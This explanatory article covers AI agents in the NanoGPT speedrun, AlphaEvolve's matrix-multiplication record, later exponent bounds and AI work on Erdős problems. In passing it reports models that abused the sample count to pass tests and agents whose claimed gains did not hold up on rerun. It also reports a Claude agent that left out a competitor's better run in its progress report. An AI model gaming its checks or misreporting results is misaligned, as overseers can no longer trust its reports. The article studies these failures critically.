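METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, the horizons fall to $120 and $160. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR also thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. It expects a better scaffold to make the gains cheaper, but not much larger.

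### Two different human baselines

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for AI agents, used a newer track of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. A step is one update of the model's weights, and a method that takes fewer but slower steps can win. Contestants can change only the starting weights, the settings and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns the model's errors into updates. They can't change the data or the model's architecture.

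Prime Intellect has published two experiments on this track, and their results seem to conflict on whether agents beat people. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) covers two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. Kirgis and colleagues almost certainly mean this result when they list the speedrun as a case of agents exceeding the human baseline.

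Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, covers 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight H200 chips, and the agents had no internet access. They started from a tuned version of the standard method that needed 3,290 steps. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, took 8.7 days and cut that to 2,726, but the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Fable 5 therefore closed 564 steps of the 690-step gap between the starting point and the human record, or 81.7%.

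| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent result | 2,930 steps (Opus 4.7) | 2,726 steps (Fable 5) |
| Human result used for comparison | 2,990 steps | 2,600 steps |
| Could the agents see human entries? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Agent ahead by 60 steps | Agent behind by 126 steps |

In May the agents built on methods that people had just published, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or enforce the rules. In August the agents had to find the improvements without seeing the human entries. Fable 5's result is better evidence of independent work, even though only the May result beat the human one.

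Both ends of the 690-step gap are somewhat uncertain. The contest had accepted the starting method at 3,250 steps, but the method needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. The contest had not yet accepted the claimed human record of 2,600 steps. If the record method also needed 40 extra steps to pass Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

Fable 5 made about half of its gains after the first day. It had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which was a saving of 280 steps, and it saved another 284 over the following week. The August post doesn't list everything in the final recipe, but it describes the changes that worked across the runs, such as limiting the size of weights and updates, keeping the learning rate (the size of each update) high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training.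 When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

### How luck looks like progress

The final loss varies between runs of the same code because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights. Prime Intellect accepted a recipe only if its average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28. A recipe whose true average loss was exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

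These figures imply that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013. In a normal distribution, a result at least 3.09 standard deviations better than the mean occurs once in a thousand times. The standard deviation of an eight-run average is that of a single run divided by √8, so the standard deviation of a single run is about 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect and runs each once. On average, the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. The best useless change will therefore seem to lower the loss by 2.5 × 0.0013, or about 0.003, which is more than twice the required margin. An agent that keeps the winner and repeats the process can build up a long list of apparent improvements that have no effect. Running each change more times reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

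| Runs of each change | Standard deviation of the average loss | Apparent gain from the best of 100 useless changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |
| 40 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

Even an eight-run test with a one-in-a-thousand error rate becomes unreliable if an agent can repeat it often enough. If an agent submits 100 useless changes and each passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one passes is 10%. With 650, about as many variants as GPT-5.5 produced in METR's experiment, the chance is 48%. A better method is to screen changes using little compute and then rerun only the winner with new seeds, since a change that won by luck will usually lose its advantage.

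METR took every solution that had been reported as an improvement and reran it at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to speed up training, but the reruns showed that their final code was no faster than the baseline. Someone who saw only the agents' own progress charts would have concluded that all six models had made improvements.

Prime Intellect chose the eight seeds and kept the agents from changing them, partly because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the test. An agent that submits many variants could still find a recipe that happens to suit those eight seeds, so a final test on new ones would be worthwhile. But luck is very unlikely to explain a gain of 564 steps. The company's own test added only 40 steps to the starting method's count, which suggests that noise accounts for tens of steps, not hundreds. The concern is more serious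 for GPT-5.5, whose entire gain in the August experiment was 56 steps.

Selection also affects the ranking of the models. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about 24 hours. At that point, two runs of the same model with the same scaffold were about 54 steps apart. *The Life of a Negative Result*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that 16 of the 18 gaps between neighbours in the final ranking are no larger than this. Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Claude Opus 5, but it ran three times as long, and after 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead. The results are much better evidence for a division into strong and weak models than for an exact order.

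The experiment partly measured how well agents recognise noise. Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated how much results vary between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agents measured this variation themselves, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the table. In 42, they also found that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs don't repeat calculations exactly. These differences are much smaller than those between seeds. An agent that knows this can test two recipes on the same seed and detect differences between them that would otherwise require many more training runs.

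### New ideas, recombinations and tuning

A valid record can come from a new method, a new combination of old methods or a better choice of settings. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. The models mostly tried the same ideas, all similar to published ones, and differed in how well they tested them. Grok 4.5, for example, twice abandoned a useful change called row normalization because of scaling bugs in its own code.

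In one set of runs in the May experiment, Prime Intellect tested the agents' originality by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The record of 2,930 steps came from the ordinary runs, and its recipe relied heavily on recent human work. One component was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon, the standard optimizer in this track. Opus found it only because staff had to restart the agent, which then downloaded the latest human entries. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

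METR asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes its two best agents made. The speedups below are the agents' intermediate estimates, so they add up to more than the confirmed totals.

| Agent's change | Estimated speedup | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave the last stage a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that loads the training text | 0.4% | Good |
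| GPT-5.5 averaged the output layer's weights before the final check | 0.5% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 let the model look back over less text in the last stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end until the loss reached the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model when the loss was within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |

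The maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas would be acceptable, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. The rejected changes did lower the training time on the test, which is all a timer measures, but they were fitted so closely to one loss target that they would probably not help anyone with a different target.

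However, most human records aren't profound either. When METR classified the 77 records, shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21x of the 31x speedup. Techniques imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun only 1.6. Originality is therefore a poor guide to the size of a gain in this contest, though it may be a better guide to how useful the gain is elsewhere. For example, developers later used Muon, which was invented for the speedrun, to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

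Agents can also make contributions that don't fit the scale from shallow to profound. Station, an agent that shares credit for record 72 with a person, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that METR notes people had missed for months.

Someone judging originality has to know the contest's history, because the prior art often appears nowhere else. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the improvements from the second half of 2025 had not appeared outside the contest's code repository. The finished code also reveals little about how someone found an idea. For one record, METR asked a language model to estimate the human effort from the code and discussion, and it estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered spending 40.

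An agent's logs can show that it was remembering an answer. In earlier runs, METR started agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named value embeddings, the change behind record 14. Someone who read only the finished code might have taken that change for an independent discovery. METR discarded those runs as evidence and started again from record 78, after checking that none of the models could name later records. The agents in Prime Intellect's August experiment had no internet access, so they couldn't look up answers, but they could still have remembered methods from their training data. This is another reason that closing most of the gap to an existing record is weaker evidence of originality than setting a new record.

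A language model may not be a reliable judge of these contests. In May, Prime Intellect used a Claude agent to report on the progress of both competitors. The agent listed 3,027 steps as the best result from Codex, the GPT-5.5 agent, although Codex had a run at 2,949 that appeared to pass the statistical test. The Claude agent left that run out because Codex hadn't committed it to the shared repository, but it included other uncommitted runs in the same answer.

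### How much of research is a climb

The speedrun is one of several recent climbs in which agents have made large gains. Kirgis and colleagues also list the automated weak-to-strong researcher that Wen and colleagues built in 2026. In that project, parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one, and a program scored the trained model. The agents beat the result of a limited human effort. That comparison doesn't show whether their method would help other models or work at a larger scale.

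Anthropic has a task in which its models speed up training code. The speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. This suggests that the models improved a lot, but the 52x isn't comparable to the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 achieved in the speedrun, because code that nobody has optimised contains many easy gains. The speedrun's contributors achieved a 31-fold speedup, and the early gains were by far the easiest.

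People disagree about what such climbs show about an agent's ability to do research. The case for taking them seriously is that the results are hard to fake on a well-designed test, and that the human records show how difficult each further gain is. Much of AI progress also consists of measurable gains in efficiency. METR cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to train a model at GPT-2's level about 700-fold since 2019. An agent that could reliably find such gains would speed up AI development even if it never had an original idea.

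Kirgis and colleagues object that hill-climbing can't choose a question or recognise a failed approach. The August runs partly answer the second point. The stronger agents returned to failed ideas and dropped ideas that had once worked. Opus 5 set a new personal best by returning to a setting it had given up on, and Kimi K3 deleted two parts of an earlier record after another change made them useless. In May, Opus 4.7 had been much worse at judging when to stop. It repeatedly announced that it had exhausted its options, and spent a total of about 22 hours of its first run waiting for instructions. But the stronger agents in August could measure the effect of each decision within hours. When agents had to answer a research question without a score, they rarely recovered from a bad choice of direction, as a later case describes.

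AI as Normal Technology accepts that agents will bring quick progress on tasks with a clear score, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress in general. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If agents make the measurable part of AI research 100 times faster, and that part is half of the work, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If that part is 95% of the work, research goes about 17 times as fast.

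The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of AI research people can turn into a score. The speedrun can't show that, but it could provide evidence about whether agents that improve a score can also produce ideas of wider value. The most convincing evidence would be an optimizer that an agent invented for the speedrun without seeing a human version, and that developers then adopted for large models, as they did Muon.

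## The 48-multiplication matrix algorithm and the dispute over its importance

Training times in the speedrun vary from run to run, so a grader needs many repeats to tell a real gain from luck. A formula for multiplying matrices has no such noise. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best comparable one since 1969. Anyone with a laptop can confirm that the new method works, but people have since argued about whether it was new and whether it matters.

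### From 64 multiplications to 49

A matrix is a table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, term by term, and adding the results. For 2×2 matrices this takes two multiplications for each of the four entries, or eight in total.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top-right entry of their product is af + bh. Strassen computes a(f − h) and (a + b)h. Their sum is af − ah + ah + bh, which equals af + bh. This takes two multiplications, the same as computing af + bh directly, but each of the two products is also used in another entry. Sharing products gives all four entries from seven multiplications.

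Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, which is too many to justify saving one multiplication when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can themselves be matrices, called blocks. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 blocks the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while adding them takes only a million additions, so avoiding one block multiplication saves far more work than the extra additions create. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again for each block multiplication, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

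Mathematicians write all methods of this kind in the same form:

AB = L₁(A)·R₁(B)·P₁ + L₂(A)·R₂(B)·P₂ + … + L_r(A)·R_r(B)·P_r

Each L(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and each R(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B. Multiplying the two sums counts as one multiplication. Additions and multiplications by constants are not counted. P is a table of constants giving how much of the product L(A)R(B) to add to each entry of the answer. The whole expression is called a rank-r decomposition, and Strassen's has r = 7. In one of its seven terms, L is a, R is f − h, and P has a 1 in both entries of its right-hand column.

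Checking a decomposition of 4×4 multiplication is simple but tedious. A, B and the answer each have 16 entries, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 ways to choose one entry from each. For every choice, the r terms must add up to 1 if the ordinary method uses that pair of entries in that part of the answer, and to 0 otherwise. With 48 terms, this means adding about 197,000 small products, which a computer does in moments. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which sets the next record as an open challenge, requires exact fractions rather than decimals, so rounding can't hide an error. Outsiders soon checked AlphaEvolve's formula too, including a user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* who reports confirming it with SymPy, a free algebra program.

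### How AlphaEvolve searched

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop much like the one Sakana used for kernels. People supply a starting program and a way to score it. Two of Google's Gemini models, one fast and one more capable, propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new program, then stores it in a database. An evolutionary algorithm picks which stored programs to show the models next.

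AlphaEvolve used a language model to improve a search program, and that program found the formula with 48 multiplications. DeepMind supplied a bare skeleton of the program, which AlphaEvolve developed into a numerical search for the formula's coefficients. Such a search starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the program, including changes to the starting values, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the numbers.

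DeepMind claimed an improvement on Strassen's algorithm for complex-valued matrices, describing Strassen's as "previously known as the best in this setting". Complex numbers include the square root of −1, which the new algorithm uses. Readers can easily miss the phrase "in this setting", but most of the dispute about novelty was over what it excludes.

### Winograd's 48 and Waksman's 46

In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd had published a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It relies on the identity

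(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

The first two terms on the right make up half the sum for one entry of the answer, and they take one multiplication instead of two. The other two terms have to be subtracted. Since a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, a program can compute them once per row or column and reuse them. The 16 entries take two multiplications each, or 32 in all. The corrections take 8 more for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48.

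In 1970 Abraham Waksman improved this to 46. Methods for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications were therefore more than half a century old when DeepMind made its claim. Readers could easily think DeepMind was claiming the first such method, because the introduction to its technical paper described a 56-year-old open problem using the word "rank" without explaining what that implied.

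However, Winograd's identity holds only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Multiplying out the left side gives b₂a₂, which he replaced with a₂b₂. This is valid for numbers but not for matrices, where AB and BA usually differ. His method therefore fails when the entries are blocks, and so does Waksman's. A rank-r decomposition always keeps the part from A on the left and the part from B on the right, so it works on blocks of any size.

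AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a rank-47 decomposition, but only for binary arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Because 2 equals 0 in this arithmetic, a formula that leaves an unwanted 2 somewhere is still correct, but it is wrong for ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve's record was the first rank-48 decomposition over the complex numbers, as Epoch AI also puts it. This was the first method with fewer than 49 multiplications that works for ordinary numbers and can also be used on blocks. An entry in the University of Lille's catalogue of record algorithms, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, gives a version without complex numbers that Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published later in 2025.

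| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Works on blocks? | Numbers it works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | Yes | All |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | No | All |
| Strassen used twice, 1969 | 49 | Yes | All |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | No | Any that allow division by 2 |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Yes | Binary arithmetic only |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Real and complex, using complex arithmetic |
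| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Real and complex, without needing complex arithmetic |

A program that scores decompositions would never have found this prior art, because Winograd's and Waksman's methods aren't decompositions. People who knew the older papers had to find those methods, and people who understood why it matters whether a method works on blocks had to recognize that the record still stands.

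### What one multiplication is worth

Researchers usually compare matrix multiplication methods by their exponent, the power of n in the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3. A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications can be applied recursively to blocks, through k levels, to multiply matrices of size n = 4ᵏ with 48ᵏ multiplications. Its exponent is therefore log₄ 48, or about 2.792, slightly lower than Strassen's log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

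For matrices with 4,096 rows, the new method takes 12.2 billion multiplications, 12% fewer than the 13.8 billion Strassen's takes. But Dario Bini and three colleagues had already reached an exponent of 2.780 with a different method in 1979, and the record was about 2.371 when AlphaEvolve appeared. To match that record, a 4×4 method would have to use at most 26 multiplications.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) used this comparison to question the result's importance. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who says he is no expert on these problems, doubted that the result had any practical value or much theoretical interest. He also objected to the method's use of complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the method would need at least 50 real multiplications and perhaps 144. This was a good objection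 in June 2025, but it no longer applies now that there is a version without complex numbers.

The additions are a more lasting problem. AlphaEvolve's formula needed 1,264 of them before anyone tried to simplify it, while applying Strassen's method twice can take only 132. The Lille catalogue lists a much more efficient variant from 2026 that takes about 7.375 × n^2.792 operations, including additions. A well-known version of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.807. The 2026 variant needs fewer operations only when n passes about a million, and a matrix of that size has a trillion entries. Real programs stop dividing into blocks long before they reach single numbers, so these formulas don't predict running times, but they do suggest that the 12% saving would be hard to achieve in practice. Most software doesn't use Strassen's method either, because the ordinary method makes better use of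 a computer's memory.

The same DeepMind announcement includes another matrix multiplication result with much clearer practical value. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. Google DeepMind reports that this made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The result broke no mathematical record, and outsiders can't check it as they can check the 48-multiplication algorithm, but Davis found the practical gains among the most impressive parts of the work.

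The record's defenders can argue that it was hard to achieve. Among methods that also work on matrix blocks, none had used fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers in 56 years, and DeepMind's specialised system had beaten 49 only in binary. AlphaEvolve is a general tool that DeepMind also used on data-centre scheduling and geometry. Davis credited it for this breadth and for needing thousands of attempts where its predecessor, FunSearch, had needed millions.

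Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) why small matrices are especially important to the field. It is hard for a person to look at a 100×100 matrix and think of the best algorithm, but a fast method for small matrices also gives a fast one for large matrices. The catalogue entry lists three follow-up papers on the 48-multiplication method from 2025 and 2026, so specialists evidently considered it worth improving, whether or not it is useful to programmers.

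Both sides have a point, since they measure different things. The record was a real advance on a problem where nobody had improved the best result for decades, but it did not improve the best exponent, and nobody has shown that it makes computing more efficient.

Davis's comments on what DeepMind left out are harder to answer. AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improving on it in about 20%. DeepMind published the statements of only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve improved, and did not report how much human time, computing or trial and error any of the problems took. These omissions affect any estimate of how easily AlphaEvolve could produce another record, though not the correctness of the 48-multiplication formula.

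### From 2.371339 to 2.25

AlphaEvolve later contributed to the record for the exponent itself. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026). The team included Vassilevska Williams, Josh Alman and Renfei Zhou, who had all worked on the previous record.

For about 40 years, every improvement to the upper bound on the exponent had used the laser method, an indirect way of designing algorithms that Strassen introduced. The modern form of the method requires specialists to choose a large set of numbers. Any choice that satisfies certain conditions proves an upper bound, so an optimiser can search for a good one. The team reformulated the problem to run on GPUs, which let them increase the number of adjustable values from about 25,000 to 7 million. Their own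 optimiser lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then let AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimiser, running each new version for about five hours on one GPU, and the total improvement rose to 0.000162.

AlphaEvolve thus produced about 40% of a small gain, and its part depended on work people had already done. The researchers then rounded the solution to fractions and verified the bound in exact arithmetic. They note that most gains since 1990 have been similar in size, and they expect that a much larger one would need new mathematical ideas.

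Such a gain came within weeks, from OpenAI. On 2 October it released a machine-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This was an improvement of about 0.121, nearly 750 times as large as the one in August. (An earlier preprint from the same collection had reached 2.258.)

| Exponent | Year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | Ordinary method |
| 2.807 | 1969 | Strassen's 7 multiplications for 2×2 |
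| 2.792 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications for 4×4 |
| 2.780 | 1979 | Bini and colleagues |
| 2.376 | 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd's laser method |
| 2.371339 | 2025 | Alman and colleagues |
| 2.371177 | August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues |
| 2.25 | October 2026 | OpenAI |

The improvement can be called important for both its size and the idea behind it, which Li (2026) identifies in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*. The laser method assembles a large matrix multiplication from many small ones. An index that labels rows in one piece may label columns in another, so the pieces don't fit together. Strassen got around this by giving up part of the structure. The new proof shows that pieces of the same type can be combined, with a loss that becomes negligible over many copies. When Li applies this to the example in Strassen's 1987 paper, the exponent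 falls from 2.479 to 2.322 in a single step, lower than decades of refinements had brought it. Researchers had also proved that a broad version of the laser method, applied to the construction everyone was using, could never get below 2.3078.

Others quickly built on the proof. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, replaced part of the original argument and extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary division. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the proof into an explicit algorithm, which the original had not provided. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, notes that the original proof gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. Pass calls his own version "galactic", the term for an algorithm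 with so much hidden overhead that nobody will ever run it.

The 9/4 bound does no better than the 48-multiplication formula on Davis's practical test. It matters more because other mathematicians can use the idea behind it on other problems. A grader could have checked the formula without understanding it, but to recognise the value of the 9/4 proof, she would need to know what 40 years of earlier methods could not do.

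OpenAI went further on 24 November, releasing a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would mean that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the value to be 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reported on 30 November that no specialist had yet publicly assessed this second proof.

### How much the evolutionary search adds

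Even when a record is real, it isn't obvious how much the language model, the evolutionary search and the people who set up the problem each contributed. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the search mattered by replacing it with a much cruder method.

The researchers tried two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first generates many programs independently with a language model and keeps the best one. The second generates a batch of programs, gives the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and generates another batch. AlphaEvolve isn't publicly available, so they compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system from Sakana. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem.

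Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. The batch method's average rank among the three methods was slightly better than ShinkaEvolve's. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget.

How people posed the problem mattered much more. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the aim is to make a certain number as small as possible. The best earlier value was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve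 found its best published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes such advice, but in only one of three runs without the advice.

This evidence has gaps. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the differences may be luck. The simple methods also did far worse than AlphaEvolve on one problem, the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached only 438. ShinkaEvolve, which also uses evolutionary search, reached only 402, so evolutionary search alone doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's result. A larger budget or a better starting point might explain it.

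Matrix multiplication was not among the nine problems, so nobody knows whether simple sampling would have found the 48-multiplication algorithm. A fair test would give a model DeepMind's skeleton program and scoring code, then let it sample independently until the cost matched AlphaEvolve's. The setup seems to have mattered here too. Gideoni and colleagues note that, by DeepMind's own account, adding human knowledge to the code occasionally helped AlphaEvolve find better matrix algorithms. In the August work on the exponent, the human reformulation and optimiser produced most of the gain before AlphaEvolve began. Like the agents' work on the speedrun, this kind of search improves solutions step by step within a setup that people chose.

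### The challenge of 47

Epoch AI lists finding a rank-47 decomposition over the complex numbers as an open problem. It says few people believe 48 is the minimum, but rates the problem only "moderately interesting". A solution would lower the exponent of the 4×4 method from 2.792 to 2.777, still far above the record low.

Epoch also warns that someone might solve the problem with more computing power and no mathematical insight. Such a solution would be new and would pass the checker immediately. To judge its importance, a specialist would have to see whether the 47 products follow a pattern that might extend to larger matrices or are just coefficients that happen to work.

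A formula found by numerical search can still give mathematicians something to study. The Lille catalogue lists 64 symmetries for the version of the 48-multiplication method that avoids complex numbers. Each symmetry is a transformation that only rearranges the 48 products, so the formula has far more structure than a random list of coefficients would.

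## Erdős problems and the count of failed or rediscovered solutions

To judge what was new about the 48-multiplication formula, people had to know two papers from 1968 and 1970. Finding such earlier work is much harder when AI systems work through hundreds of problems at once, as they have with the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and posed many questions, mostly about whole numbers, networks and arrangements of points. He offered cash prizes for some of them. A few of his questions became central to their fields, but many attracted almost no attention.

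In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős problems on a public website. By September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the site became a testing ground for AI because most of the problems are in areas of mathematics where language models do relatively well, and because they range from easy to extremely hard.

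### What "open" means

The site marks each problem as open or solved. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom explaining that "open" means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." Such papers are easy to miss because Erdős scattered his problems across many sources. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, in some cases because someone had found or verified a proof that was years old.

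In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, and it gave him a reference to a published solution. He told Scientific American that this went so well he contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more open problems and partial solutions to 11 others. Sellke's public announcement accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open".

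Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found existing papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. No one disputed the proofs. Bloom could correct the claim because he knew that "open" on the site meant only that he wasn't aware of a solution.

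Some of the criticism misdescribed what the model did. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. But by Sawhney's account, ChatGPT's output had indicated that there was a reference. People at OpenAI presented the references as new solutions.

Finding existing solutions was also useful, and a reference is much quicker to check than a new proof. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, note that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that were already solved. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October, mostly through literature searches.

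However, the same mistake soon happened again. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model had resolved an Erdős problem on its own before any human had. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Failing to find an earlier solution is the best evidence of novelty that a literature search can give, though someone may still find one.

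### 700 problems and four new answers

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, measured how common such rediscoveries are. They gave 700 problems marked open on Bloom's site to Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini. An AI checker discarded most of the attempts, and human experts then examined the rest.

| Outcome | Number |
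|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate answers left after the AI check | 212 |
| Candidate answers that experts graded | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but only under a reading that missed the point of the question | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

All 200 graded answers had passed the AI check, yet 137 (68.5%) were flawed. Only 4 (2%) were apparently new solutions, even after a filter had removed most of the bad answers. Bloom complains that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system has written the proof, checked it and written it up. The high error rate among the 200 answers is a good reason not to rely on the AI's check in such papers.

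At one stage, nine of the answers looked new. That number fell as earlier solutions turned up, and a February revision moved problem 935 into the rediscovered group, leaving four new answers and nine old ones. Quanta Magazine gives the same count, but the paper's abstract still gives five and eight. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it. A grader who sees only the proof can't tell this from an independent rediscovery.

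The four new answers are uneven. The answers to problems 652 and 1051 resolve the whole question. The answer to 652 depends on a theorem that Aletheia stated with the wrong exponents and cited to a paper nobody could find, but the logic worked once people corrected the exponents. Barreto checked the answer to 1051 in Lean, and it led to a more general theorem in a follow-up paper. Aletheia answered the first half of problem 1040 correctly but got the second half wrong.

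The fourth, problem 654, asks about n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle. Must at least one of them have nearly n different distances to the others? Aletheia showed that the answer is no by placing half of the points on the horizontal axis, at powers of 2 on both sides of the centre, and the other half on the vertical axis, at powers of 3.

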